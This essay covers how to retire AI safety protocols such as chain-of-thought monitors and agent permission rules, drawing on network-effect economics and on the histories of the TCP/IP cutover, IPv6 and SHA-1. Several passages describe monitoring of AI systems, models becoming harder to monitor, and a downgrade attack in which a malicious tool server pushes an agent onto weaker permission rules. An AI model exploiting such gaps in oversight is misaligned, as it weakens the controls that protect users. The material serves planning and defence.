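# How to Retire AI Safety Protocols After They Are Widely Deployed

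## What an AI safety protocol is and why a deployed one is hard to replace

An AI safety protocol is an agreed procedure or technical standard that several organisations use to test, oversee or constrain AI systems. The term is broader here than in computer networking, where a protocol is the set of rules that two machines follow to exchange data. It includes tests with a fixed scoring rule and working practices that competing companies share. To *retire* a protocol is to take it out of use, a process that begins with the decision to end it and finishes when the last user has gone, which can be years later. A protocol's *installed base* consists of the people and software that already depend on it, the contracts that mention it, and the stored results that make sense only in its terms.

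Some of these protocols are for oversight. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers have a second model read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. Other protocols are for evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and developers weigh the scores when they decide whether to release a model. One example is a coding benchmark that OpenAI has since asked the industry to drop. Protocols for agent safety include permission rules. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects AI agents to outside tools and data, users must explicitly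 consent to data access and operations, and the host application may not pass their data to a server without that consent.

Protocols like these can go out of date quickly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. Sixteen months later, the experiments in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggested that models become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. The method may well have to be replaced while many organisations still rely on it, and the difficulty is doing so without leaving people less protected.

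### What holds an old protocol in place

A protocol is often worth more to each user the more others use it, which economists call a network effect. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes a direct effect, the ability to communicate with more people, from an indirect one, in which a large installed base attracts complementary products and these attract more users. MCP has strong indirect effects, since each tool that supports the standard makes it more useful to people who build agents. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, the packages programmers use to build on it, after a fourfold rise within the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't count users, but it gives an idea of how much software a change to the standard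 could affect. Evaluation also has network effects, because organisations that write their tests for a common toolkit, such as AISI's Inspect, can run one another's tests and check one another's results.

Switching costs are the burden a user bears in changing over, regardless of what everybody else does. The Agentic AI Foundation expects many companies to tie MCP's authorisation rules into their existing identity and access systems, and a company that has done so cannot easily change one without affecting the other. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an elaborate internal oversight system that starts with probes on a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Changing what the reviewer reads would probably require retuning and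 retesting most of the later stages.

Replacing a deployed protocol also means losing protection while the new method is unproven, a problem that buyers of ordinary software seldom face. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers deploy internally, so a lab has little else to rely on during a change. The obvious substitute for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is one that sees only its actions and final outputs, and monitors of that kind did far worse in OpenAI's tests.

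Past results also make an old test hard to replace. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and identifying trends like these requires results for the newest system that can be compared with those for the oldest. A new test has no past results. Its designers can produce some by running older models through it, if those models are still available, but they cannot simply convert the old scores if the two tests measure different things.

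Replacing a protocol can also mean rewriting the company policies, contracts and laws that mention it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and has so far relied partly on the chain of thought for it. If the chain of thought stops being informative, the company has to rewrite the argument as well as the software. Formal standards are further off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work out practices with developers that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Once contracts or statutes cite such a standard, retiring it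 means amending those texts too, and a contract usually changes only with the consent of everyone who signed it.

### Excess inertia

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could stay on an old standard even though every firm in it would be better off on a new one, an outcome they called excess inertia. Their answer depends on what the firms know about each other. Suppose two firms choose one after the other, and both would rather be together on the new standard. If each knows this about the other, the first firm switches because it can be certain the second will follow. If neither knows how much the other wants the change, each may wait for the other to begin, and the industry stays on the old standard. Talking beforehand does not necessarily help, since a firm may have reasons to misstate what it wants.

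Suppose six labs use the same oversight protocol. The old protocol is worth 2 to a lab in its own right, and a new one would be worth 4. Each lab also gains 1 for every other lab using the same protocol, and switching subtracts 1. Each lab's payoff is 2 + 5 = 7 if all six stay on the old protocol and 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 if all six switch, but a lab that switches alone gets only 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The table shows the payoffs at each stage, assuming the switching stops there.

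| Labs on the new protocol | Each lab on the new | Each lab on the old | Next lab, if it switches | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7 | 3 | 42 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 30 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 37 |
| 6 | 8 | – | – | 48 |

If *k* other labs have switched, a lab gets 3 + *k* by switching too and 7 − *k* by staying, so it gains by switching once at least three others have.

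Suppose instead that the labs choose in turn, and each knows all these numbers. Once three have adopted the new protocol, all the rest will follow. The third lab can foresee this, so it knows that switching will eventually earn it 8. The second lab can foresee what the third will do, and the first can foresee what the second will do, so the first lab switches and inertia no longer keeps the labs on the old protocol. This reasoning is fairly convincing with two labs, but with six the first lab has to trust a chain of predictions about predictions, which a single lab can break if it has different preferences or is slow to get legal approval. Suppose the first lab thinks that either all the others will follow or none will. It gains 1 if they follow and loses 4 if they don't, so switching is worthwhile only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that they will follow.

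A founding group of three makes this much easier. If three labs commit to switching together, each risks losing at most 2, which would leave it with a payoff of 5, and needs to be only a little more than two-thirds sure that the others will follow. The founders also have more reason to expect this, because each remaining lab now gets 6 by switching and 4 by staying, so switching is better for it whatever the other two do. Two founders would not be enough, because the next lab would get 5 either way and have no reason to switch. The founders can protect themselves by each promising to switch only if the other two do. None of them gains by breaking this promise, because once two have switched, the third gets 5 by staying and at least 5 by switching, even if no other lab follows.

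So far the example has assumed that labs switch one after another without delay. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines gradual transitions away from an installed base. Early adopters then bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility, and excess inertia can return even if all the parties know what the others want. The upper rows of the table show why. A lone pioneer gets 3 while each lab it left gets 6, and with two pioneers the figures are 4 and 5. Labs that have moved are better off than those that stayed only once a third lab has switched. If months pass between switches, no lab will want to spend them as one of the first two. Three labs that switch together avoid that period, but they still reach the low point in the last column, where the six labs' combined total is 27, down from 42 at the start, so a slow transition hurts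 every lab even if it ends well.

An installed base can also produce the opposite fault. Farrell and Saloner showed that, because users who stay behind are stranded as others leave, there may be "excess momentum", a rush to the new standard that does more harm than good. Suppose that three of the six labs have written the old protocol into so many contracts that switching costs them 3.5 each instead of 1. The other three, the founding group, move first. The labs with the contracts had 7 each before anyone moved. They now get 4 each if they stay and 5.5 each if they follow together, so they follow. The founders gain 3 in total and the followers lose 4.5, so the six labs together are worse off than if no one had switched.

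Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a new product in advance can be critical, plausibly because users who know it is coming can wait for it instead of adding to the old product's installed base. The closest equivalent for safety protocols is *deprecation*, a formal notice that a protocol still works but is being phased out. *Removal* comes later, when the old protocol stops working or others stop accepting it.

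How much of this applies to AI labs is debatable. Some economists doubt that excess inertia is common. Farrell and Simcoe report that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and argue that markets typically settle on the best available technology as long as the benefits of changing exceed the costs. Inertia can also be sensible. If the new protocol in the example were worth 3 to a lab instead of 4, each lab would still get 7 after all labs switched, so they would lose nothing by keeping the old protocol.

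The example also leaves out that much of the value of safety goes to people outside the labs. Suppose the new protocol is still worth 4, but 1.5 of that is protection for the public, so the lab gets only 2.5. A full switch now gives each lab 2.5 + 5 − 1 = 6.5, less than the 7 it already has. No founding group will form, however well the labs communicate, even though society as a whole would gain. The labs would switch only if someone outside paid them or required them to.

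### Flag day or coexistence

The *cutover* is the moment or period when users move from the old protocol to the new one. On a *flag day*, everyone must switch on the same date. Under *coexistence*, both protocols work for a while. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), usually cited as RFC 8170, compares the two approaches for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the Internet's technical direction. If the new protocol is backwards compatible, each party can switch in its own time. Otherwise, planners must choose between a flag day and coexistence, and with a large number of parties a flag day becomes "impractical or even impossible".

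In the six-lab example, a flag day would take everyone from 7 to 8 in one step and avoid the worse outcomes in the middle of the table. Six labs could perhaps manage that, but it is hard to see how everyone who builds on MCP could. A flag day also depends on the new protocol working immediately. A *protection gap* is a time, or a group of users, for which neither the old nor the new safeguard works. If a new monitor fails on the day the labs turn off the old one, all of them have a protection gap at the same time.

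Coexistence guards against that but requires maintaining two mechanisms. The overlap can be long, and Thaler points out that the longer it lasts, the more new users the old mechanism may gain, which makes the transition more painful. Sometimes nobody plans to remove the old mechanism. For example, the designers of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages, did not aim to end the use of HTTP/1.1. For a safety protocol, keeping both versions indefinitely makes sense only if the old one is still good enough to rely on.

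Running two protocols at once also doubles the attack surface, as Thaler warns. An attacker can pick the weaker one where both are available, or force its use by claiming not to understand the stronger one. This is a *downgrade*, a term that covers any return to the weaker protocol while both remain acceptable, whether someone pushes users back or they drift back. For example, a malicious tool server could claim that it supports only an older set of permission rules, and an agent that tries to be accommodating would then apply those rules. In evaluation, a downgrade can happen without an attacker, because a developer can report whichever of two tests makes its model look better as long as evaluators accept either.

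Somebody therefore has to end the overlap, and this may be a *gatekeeper*, a party whose refusal to accept the old protocol forces others to change. In the six-lab example, a gatekeeper that lowered the old protocol's value by more than 4 would make switching worthwhile even for a lab acting alone, so no founding group would be needed. Farrell and Simcoe describe gentler ways for an industry to reach compatibility, in which users converge one by one, firms negotiate in a standards body, or everyone follows an influential leader. If these fail, users connect incompatible systems with converters or run several at once. They add that there is little systematic evidence on how the advantages and drawbacks compare.

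### What a transition plan contains

Replacement is easier if a protocol's designers planned for it from the start, with a tested way for the parties to signal or negotiate the change. Either way, Thaler recommends a transition plan with at least six components. One is an understanding of the existing deployment. Implementers leave out optional parts and add their own extensions, so what people run often differs from the specification. Two labs might both say they monitor their models' reasoning when one reads every transcript and the other only a sample, so a replacement that suits one may not suit the other.

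The plan should also explain each party's incentives, including easily forgotten factors such as staff training, billing and legal obligations. Thaler cautions that wishful thinking can distort this analysis. Supporters of a safety measure are probably more prone to it than most, since they may assume that everyone else values protection as much as they do. A transition is easiest when the people who bear its burdens also receive its benefits, but many of the benefits of a new monitoring method may go to others.

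The plan next sets out the phases, which might be a pilot, coexistence, deprecation and removal, and when to move from each to the next. A phase can end on a fixed date, as when US regulators ended analogue television broadcasts on 12 June 2009, or when a criterion is met, such as use of the old mechanism falling below a set level. Thaler thinks criteria are more often useful than timelines, because nobody can impose a timetable on uncoordinated parties at the scale of the Internet. A plan can also combine the two. The rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, and a separate proposal for the removal itself.

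These criteria are of little use unless someone can measure them. On the Internet this can be fairly simple, since researchers can probe servers from outside and record which protocol versions they support. Nobody can probe a lab's internal oversight this way. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims, beginning with the claim that monitors cover every internal deployment. The same evaluators could check who still depends on an old monitor, though this kind of evaluation has so far been tried only in a first pilot with OpenAI.

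A contingency plan covers the case in which the transition fails. For an Internet protocol, the plan can be as simple as running both versions indefinitely, or returning to the old one while engineers repair the new one. Safety protocols do not always allow this. If a model's written reasoning no longer reveals what the model is doing, turning the old monitor back on will not restore the protection it gave. Such cases call for a *fallback*, a rule set in advance for what applies once the old protocol is gone. The rule might limit what agents may do until a working monitor is in place.

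The last component is two-way communication, so that the parties hear of the plan and can raise objections. Many of them do not follow the standards bodies and have to learn of it some other way. Thaler sees a role for an independent organisation that promotes the change and coordinates when competitors switch. Where a transition may break things for some users, a company that moves early risks losing customers to rivals that have not moved. The organisation can remove much of the fear of moving first by getting competitors to switch at about the same time.

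## Two replacements of the Internet's basic protocol: TCP/IP in 1983 and IPv6

Engineers have twice set out to replace the basic protocol that the Internet's computers use to address and exchange data. In January 1983 the ARPANET, a US Defense Department research network from which the Internet grew, switched from its original protocol to TCP/IP on a date its managers had set more than a year earlier. The first specification of IPv6, the successor to IPv4, appeared in 1995. Nobody has set a date for removing IPv4, and most large networks still run both. In each case, machines that had only the new protocol could not communicate directly with machines that had only the old one.

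### The plan for the ARPANET

Each computer on the ARPANET, called a host, was connected to a packet switch called an IMP, and the IMPs carried data between hosts. The hosts used the Network Control Program (NCP), which worked only inside that network. Robert Kahn, who designed NCP's successor with Vint Cerf, explains its limits in Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet*. An NCP address specified an output line on the ARPANET, so if that line led to another network, the address could not identify which machine there should get the message. NCP was also designed on the assumption that all data would arrive, but a radio network loses data when a vehicle enters a tunnel. In the replacement, the Internet Protocol (IP) gives machines addresses that work across networks, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) detects missing data and sends it again.

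The Defense Department adopted TCP and IP as standards in April 1980. Three months later, Major Joseph Haughney, who managed the ARPANET for the Defense Communications Agency, told the technical contact for each host that NCP would be replaced within three years. Haughney (1980), in *ARPANET Newsletter*, suggested that they start budgeting for the new software, although he did not yet have a detailed plan to give them. The cutoff came thirty months later.

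In November 1981, *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the goal for a complete switch to TCP/IP and made each organisation responsible for converting its own hosts. Work had to start by January 1982 and finish by November, which left a margin of over a month. New hosts were to use only TCP/IP. Besides installing TCP and IP, organisations had to get the services people used (remote login, file transfer and mail) running on top of them, and mail moved to a new procedure, SMTP.

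Postel planned relay hosts that ran both NCP and TCP for the year or so when some hosts would have only one of the two. They were clumsy to use. To log in to an NCP-only host from a TCP-only host, a user had to log in to the relay with a special account and then log in to the NCP-only host from there. Fetching a file took two transfers, one to the relay and another from the relay to the user's machine.

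Postel also worried that the relays would be overloaded. Only a pair made up of one NCP-only host and one TCP-only host needs a relay, so he roughly estimated the load by multiplying the numbers of each. If half of the 200 hosts he expected in January 1982 had been NCP-only and half TCP-only, there would have been 10,000 such pairs (100 × 100). But he expected most hosts to add TCP while keeping NCP, and a host with both can reach every other host directly. On his figures, the load would peak in September 1982 at 3,825 pairs, with 85 NCP-only and 45 TCP-only hosts. He called these numbers speculative, and they turned out to be far too optimistic. He had assumed that no NCP-only hosts would remain by 31 December.

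### Switching NCP off for a day

In the autumn of 1982 Haughney's successors announced a series of trials in which the IMPs would refuse NCP traffic. The first would last four hours, on 1 October, and the others a full day each, on 15 November and on 13 and 14 December. An IMP that received an NCP message would return a code meaning that communication with the destination was "administratively prohibited". Hosts without TCP would lose network access until the trial ended. A reminder sent just before the first trial read, "If you have NOT implemented TCP/IP, the end of the world is near!" The managers planned to block NCP permanently in the same way from January, so the trials tested the blocking method as well as the hosts.

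Notices from Carnegie Mellon University show how this affected a large site. In *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (Nedved, Lamb, Wactlar and colleagues, 1982), Rudy Nedved warned users that mail would be at least four hours late on 1 October, and complained that he had expected the ARPANET's managers to be nice and choose a weekend. By the December trial, Carnegie Mellon's Unix machines and one of its older mainframes could reach other TCP hosts, but few of those hosts were ready. On 23 December Howard Wactlar reported reasonably stable communication with only five sites, and expected service to be noticeably worse for several months.

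Part of the delay was outside the university's control. The manufacturer of one of its mainframe systems did not release TCP/IP software for it until 15 December, the day after the last trial. For another system, the staff could not say when they would have the software. A site can learn from a trial that it is not ready, but may be able to do little about it if it is waiting for a supplier. Trials earlier in the year might have been more useful, because there was still time then to press manufacturers or write a substitute.

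### What happened on 1 January

The IMPs began rejecting NCP traffic on schedule. Andy Malis, who wrote the code, recalled it as a simple packet filter with a list of exempt hosts. His recollection appears in a mailing-list message from Cerf (2013), *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*. To get on the list, a host's administrator had to justify the request and supply a conversion schedule, the source of the new software if known, and the names of the other hosts the host needed to reach. Anyone who had already lost access could apply by post.

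A newsletter of 13 January listed 44 addresses that could still use NCP, though it called the exemptions "relatively few". Twenty-five of them had until 1 February, and the last four, at Rochester and the University of Southern California, had until 1 May. One had no known end date. The list included the Network Information Center, which had been sending out the reminders. Not all of the 44 were late in converting. Two were test ports, and another belonged to the University of Delaware, which needed both protocols because it had agreed to relay mail between them. The devices that connected terminals to the network also kept NCP until the end of January.

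The records of how many hosts were ready are unusually good. Every week, David Smallberg tried to connect to every host in the official table, and he published the results as *Who talks TCP?*. *Summary of Smallberg surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) collected the totals. The table below gives the number of hosts that accepted a connection for each service. The percentages are recalculated from the counts because the published ones contain a few errors.

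| Survey date | Hosts listed | Remote login | File transfer | Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 315 | 83 (26%) | 70 (22%) | 63 (20%) |
| 28 December 1982 | 314 | 95 (30%) | 80 (25%) | 72 (23%) |
| 4 January 1983 | 315 | 151 (48%) | 132 (42%) | 124 (39%) |
| 22 February 1983 | 325 | 190 (58%) | 181 (56%) | 178 (55%) |

These counts understate readiness, because some hosts were switched off when Smallberg tried them and others never offered such services. Westine and colleagues thought 89 per cent was the most one could reasonably expect, so the February figure for remote login is about two-thirds of that maximum. The surveys also covered hosts on other networks, where the ARPANET's managers had no filter to apply, but the ARPANET's own hosts did no better. BTW Media, a trade publication, counted the results of the 1 February survey again and found that 115 of the 200 ARPANET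 entries accepted a remote login over TCP.

Smallberg's first survey also shows that a register of converted hosts can be unreliable. *Who talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1982) compared the survey results with the official table's entry for each host. Of the 130 hosts listed as offering remote login over TCP, 64 accepted a connection and 35 were down. Another 12 hosts accepted a connection although the table listed them neither for remote login over TCP nor for TCP in general. Someone planning the cutoff from the table alone would have thought that far more hosts were ready than could be reached.

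### Was it an overnight switch?

Bortzmeyer (2009), in *A Study of the ARPANET TCP/IP Digest*, reports the historian Ronda Hauben's view that 1 January 1983, often remembered as a flag day, was a "cutoff day" on which support for the old protocol, NCP, stopped. The surveys mostly support this view. More than a quarter of the listed hosts already accepted TCP logins weeks before the date, and the first TCP-only host had been running since at least November 1981. Some hosts had permission to keep using NCP for four more months. In the terms used here, the transition was a period of coexistence that ended in removal on a fixed date, with extensions for some of the installed base.

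The story of a sudden switch is partly true, though. The number of hosts accepting TCP logins had never passed 103 before the cutoff, and a week after the last December survey it was 151. More than half of the gain between 7 December and 22 February came in that one week. Some of the machines missing on 28 December had probably been turned off for Christmas, but that probably doesn't explain most of the jump. Many administrators seem to have put off the change until they had no choice.

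A host could also handle some services over TCP but not others. One of MIT's machines accepted remote logins and file transfers over TCP in early December but refused mail, and it still had an exemption in January. Mail caused trouble for weeks. In August 1982 the designers of SMTP had changed a comma in one of its address formats to a colon, and programs written to the old specification and those written to the new one rejected each other's messages. A fault in one widely distributed version of TCP held back the end of a message, so the sending host treated the delivery as failed and sent the message again.

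The TCP/IP Digest (1983), the mailing list on which engineers had been comparing notes about the conversion, sent out nothing between 17 December and late January, when they most needed it. The laboratory that hosted the list could not get its own mail working. When the list resumed, its editor, Mike Muuss, described the conversion as "(mostly) behind us". That may be fair, but anyone running a similar cutover should make sure that news of problems does not have to travel over the system they are replacing.

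### Why the operator could enforce the date

One agency controlled the IMPs, which carried every message between ARPANET hosts. It could retire NCP by blocking NCP traffic there, without persuading hundreds of administrators to delete the software or checking whether they had. This made the agency an especially strong gatekeeper, because a host that remained on NCP lost its connection to every other host, including those that also still used NCP.

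Administrators had reason to believe that the agency would go through with it. Two years earlier it had changed the format of the short header that hosts attach to each message, and had announced that the network would accept only the new format from 1 January 1981. In October 1980 more than fifty hosts had still not converted. Haughney sent out a list naming them, then warned that they would get "no, repeat no, ARPANET service". The network did stop accepting the old headers, and the managers cited this as a model when explaining how they would block NCP.

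The exemptions probably also helped. Without them, the agency would have had to either cut off important users or postpone the date for everyone, which would have rewarded everybody who had waited. Because the filter worked host by host, the agency could keep the date for most of the network while giving a few sites more time. It also published the exemptions' end dates, so correspondents knew when they would need the mail relay, and asking for another extension became embarrassing.

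The agency had all this power only over the ARPANET. As BTW Media points out, it could not make independent networks convert, and 128 of the 328 entries in the February survey were on other networks. Networks outside the ARPANET came to make up nearly all of the Internet as it grew.

### Why IPv6 had no deadline

IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, so the two versions cannot communicate directly. An IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for the destination, too few to hold an IPv6 address, and older equipment cannot read the different layout of an IPv6 packet. The remedies are much like those of 1982. A machine can run both versions, which engineers call dual stack, or a translator can convert between the two. Operators can also wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4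 packets to send them across an older network.

A website that adds IPv6 still needs IPv4 to serve visitors who have only IPv4, and visitors who add IPv6 still need it to reach websites that have not moved. Early adopters therefore took on extra work and could not drop any of the old work. They were in the same position as the lone pioneer in the six-lab example, except that they kept the old protocol and so lost much less.

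Meanwhile, in 1994, Kjeld Egevang and Paul Francis described an easier remedy, network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. The devices in a home have private addresses that work only on the home network. When a laptop sends a packet to the Internet, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own public one, picks a port number to identify the connection, and records both in a table. When the reply arrives at that port, the router looks up the entry and forwards the reply to the laptop. With larger equipment, an Internet provider can put many customers behind a single address in the same way.

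Egevang and Francis offered NAT as a short-term solution, but it removed most of the urgency of replacing IPv4. A company that was short of addresses could install NAT by itself, whenever it chose, and still reach the whole Internet, whereas IPv6 would relieve the shortage only once most other people had it. NAT makes it hard for outsiders to open a connection to a device behind it, and a website that blocks one abusive customer's address may block everyone who shares it. Most people mainly visit websites, so they hardly noticed these drawbacks. The Internet kept growing after the global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011.

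### How the websites moved together

By then large websites had another reason to hesitate over offering IPv6. A small number of users had faulty IPv6 connections without knowing it. When one of them visited a site that offered both versions, the browser would try IPv6 first and might wait many seconds before using IPv4. The site would seem broken, while competitors that offered only IPv4 would load normally. Google expected 99.95 per cent of users to have no trouble, but for a site with 100 million users the remaining 0.05 per cent is 50,000 people, and the first company to offer IPv6 could lose them to its rivals.

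The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the Internet's development, got the competitors to take this risk at the same time. On World IPv6 Day, 8 June 2011, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and hundreds of other organisations offered their main sites over IPv6 for 24 hours. Someone with a faulty connection would find several of the biggest sites slow that day, so they would have no obvious alternative and good reason to suspect their own equipment. Support staff knew what to expect, and engineers could measure how many users had problems. When the 24 hours ended, most participants switched IPv6 off again.

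A year later, on 6 June 2012, they turned IPv6 on permanently as part of World IPv6 Launch. Several Internet providers also committed to having at least 1 per cent of their home subscribers reach the participating sites over IPv6, and makers of home routers agreed to enable it by default. This dealt with the old excuse that websites were waiting for users and providers were waiting for websites. Browsers had also begun to try both versions of the protocol at nearly the same time and use whichever connected first, which cut the delay for a user with a faulty IPv6 connection to a fraction of a second.

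The one-day test had the same purpose as the ARPANET's trials but used the opposite method. In 1982 the managers turned off the old protocol for a day and found out who still depended on it. In 2011 the participants added IPv6 alongside IPv4, so they learned whether the new protocol did any harm but not whether anyone could do without the old one. Nobody had to give anything up, which is probably why so many competitors agreed to take part. For the same reason, the Launch, however successful, did not by itself bring the removal of IPv4 any closer.

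### Has IPv6 stalled?

Google publishes the share of its users who reach it over IPv6. The figure was below 1 per cent at the time of the Launch and had reached 45 to 50 per cent by late 2025. Growth of a few points a year would put it at about half in 2026. The share is far above the average in France and India and far below it in Spain and Italy. The Launch does not explain all of the growth, since mobile operators with millions of new customers and too few IPv4 addresses already had strong reasons to adopt IPv6.

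In 2009, before any of this, Bortzmeyer wrote of IPv6's "timid attempts" and attributed them to the Internet no longer having an authority that could impose a date. Others still consider the transition a disappointment. In 2024, Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, extrapolated from recent growth that the transition would finish around 2045. He thinks the pressure to finish has weakened because addresses now matter less. Users mostly fetch content from nearby servers run by a few large delivery companies. These companies can serve many sites from a single address and tell them apart by name.

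The transition to IPv6 may not need to finish. IPv4 still carries packets as well as ever, and a user with both versions can reach everything. Some mobile operators already run only IPv6 inside their networks and translate at the edge for sites that only support IPv4, so IPv4 could dwindle for decades without anybody having to abolish it. This seems a reasonable outcome for an ordinary communications protocol, provided that somebody maintains the translators.

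Running IPv4 and IPv6 side by side causes continuing problems, some of them easy to overlook. A company that filters its IPv4 traffic carefully but forgets about IPv6 leaves attackers a way in. New providers must buy or rent IPv4 addresses that older ones received for almost nothing. Such costs may eventually create some of the pressure to drop IPv4 that a deadline would. Since February 2024 Amazon's cloud service has charged half a cent an hour for every public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, which is trivial for a customer with one server but significant for a customer with thousands. IPv6 continues to spread, but it has barely begun to replace IPv4, because hardly anyone who has adopted it has been able to give up the older version entirely.

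### Why the outcomes differed

The two transitions went differently because IPv4 could be patched to meet new needs and NCP could not. NAT kept IPv4 usable for decades longer, but no comparable fix would have let NCP reach machines on other networks, as the Defense Department wanted. Incompatibility alone cannot explain the difference, since NCP was as incompatible with TCP as IPv4 is with IPv6. Anyone who introduces a stopgap for a failing protocol should expect it to reduce demand for the replacement, even if they intend it to be temporary.

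Authority mattered at least as much. One agency could block NCP for everyone on the ARPANET, but no one can block IPv4 on all of the Internet's more than 70,000 separately run networks. The ARPANET also had few enough hosts that its managers could list every late one and consider each request for more time individually. The leading AI labs are few enough for this too, but they have no common operator that could block an outdated protocol. In that respect they are closer to the websites of 2012, which adopted IPv6 because an outside organisation gave them a date and each could see that its competitors would do the same.

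The two transitions also differed in who bore the consequences of delay. Each ARPANET site covered the cost of its own conversion, including staff time and sometimes new equipment, but a site that did nothing lost its connection. For some systems, conversion cost too much. According to Bortzmeyer, the transition ended the use of Tenex, an operating system that had no good version of TCP/IP. With IPv6, an organisation that delays saves money, while much of the cost falls on newcomers who have to buy scarce addresses and on everyone else who has to keep supporting IPv4.

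## How browser makers ended weak web encryption

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla could make almost every website give up weak encryption, whereas nobody could block IPv4 across the Internet. The four companies decide which connections their browsers (Safari, Chrome, Edge and Firefox) will accept, and a site that all four browsers refuse loses most of its visitors. Between 2014 and 2022 they used this power to phase out SHA-1, a method for signing the certificates that identify websites, and then versions 1.0 and 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Unlike IPv4, these could do serious harm just by staying in use, because an attacker might exploit them even against people who already had better alternatives.

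### What certificates and TLS do

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate, and each browser comes with a list of authorities to trust. The authority runs the file through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short number, and signs that number instead of the whole file. SHA-1 is a hash function that produces a 160-bit number.

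A certificate authority's signature on a file is equally valid for any other file with the same hash. An attacker who can construct two such files, called a collision, could prepare a legitimate certificate for a site they own and a false one for a bank. They could then ask an authority to sign the legitimate certificate and copy the signature onto the false one. The bank cannot protect its customers by getting a certificate with a stronger hash, because the attack doesn't use the bank's own certificate. Customers remain exposed for as long as their browsers accept SHA-1 signatures.

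TLS governs the connection itself. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the browser and the server agree on a version of TLS and a cipher, the server proves its identity, and the two sides set up a secret key to encrypt everything that follows. Version 1.0 dates from 1999, 1.1 from 2006, 1.2 from 2008 and 1.3 from 2018. According to Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 84*, the two oldest versions check the handshake with SHA-1 and MD5, an even weaker hash, and offer only ciphers that are broken or open to attack. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) points out that neither version lets the two sides choose a stronger hash for their signatures. The only remedy is therefore a newer version.

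### The end of SHA-1

Cryptographers have known since 2005 that SHA-1 is weaker than its designers intended. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, recommended that authorities move away from it as soon as possible. The recommendation had no deadline, and SHA-1 stayed in wide use. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that it would not accept SHA-1 certificates after 2016 (The Hacker News, 2017).

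Google then began to pressure sites through Chrome's address bar. The plan in Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) based the severity of the warning on when a site's certificate would expire.

| Chrome version | Expires January–May 2016 | Expires June–December 2016 | Expires 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No warning | No warning | Secure, with minor errors |
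| 40 | No warning | Secure, with minor errors | Neutral, lacking security |
| 41 | Secure, with minor errors | Secure, with minor errors | Insecure |

A site owner whose certificate lasted into 2017 would see a warning more than two years before the cutoff, while one whose certificate expired in 2015 would see none and could switch to SHA-2, the family of stronger hashes, at the next renewal. Google wanted websites to stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack, but it had reason to move gradually. When Chrome dropped MD5, schools and small businesses discovered that their network software still used it and had to scramble for updates.

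In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum voted to ban certificate authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates starting 1 January 2016. Twenty-seven members voted for the ban and one certificate authority voted against it. The Forum justified the ban in *Ballot 118* (2014) by pointing out that software makers had already announced they were giving up SHA-1, so the vote largely ratified the browser makers' decision. During the debate, Mozilla's representative called a Forum rule "basically the same thing" as a rule made by the browsers (Markham, *Ballot 118*, 2014). That comparison assumed each site could present only one certificate to all its visitors, which did not remain true for long.

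The danger from SHA-1 grew faster than expected. In October 2015 researchers estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, and Microsoft and Mozilla considered bringing their cutoffs forward. By December, 84.1 per cent of the top 200,000 sites supported SHA-2, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). By then Microsoft and Mozilla had announced that Windows and Firefox would stop supporting SHA-1 in 2017, and Google committed Chrome to the same date, as VentureBeat reported.

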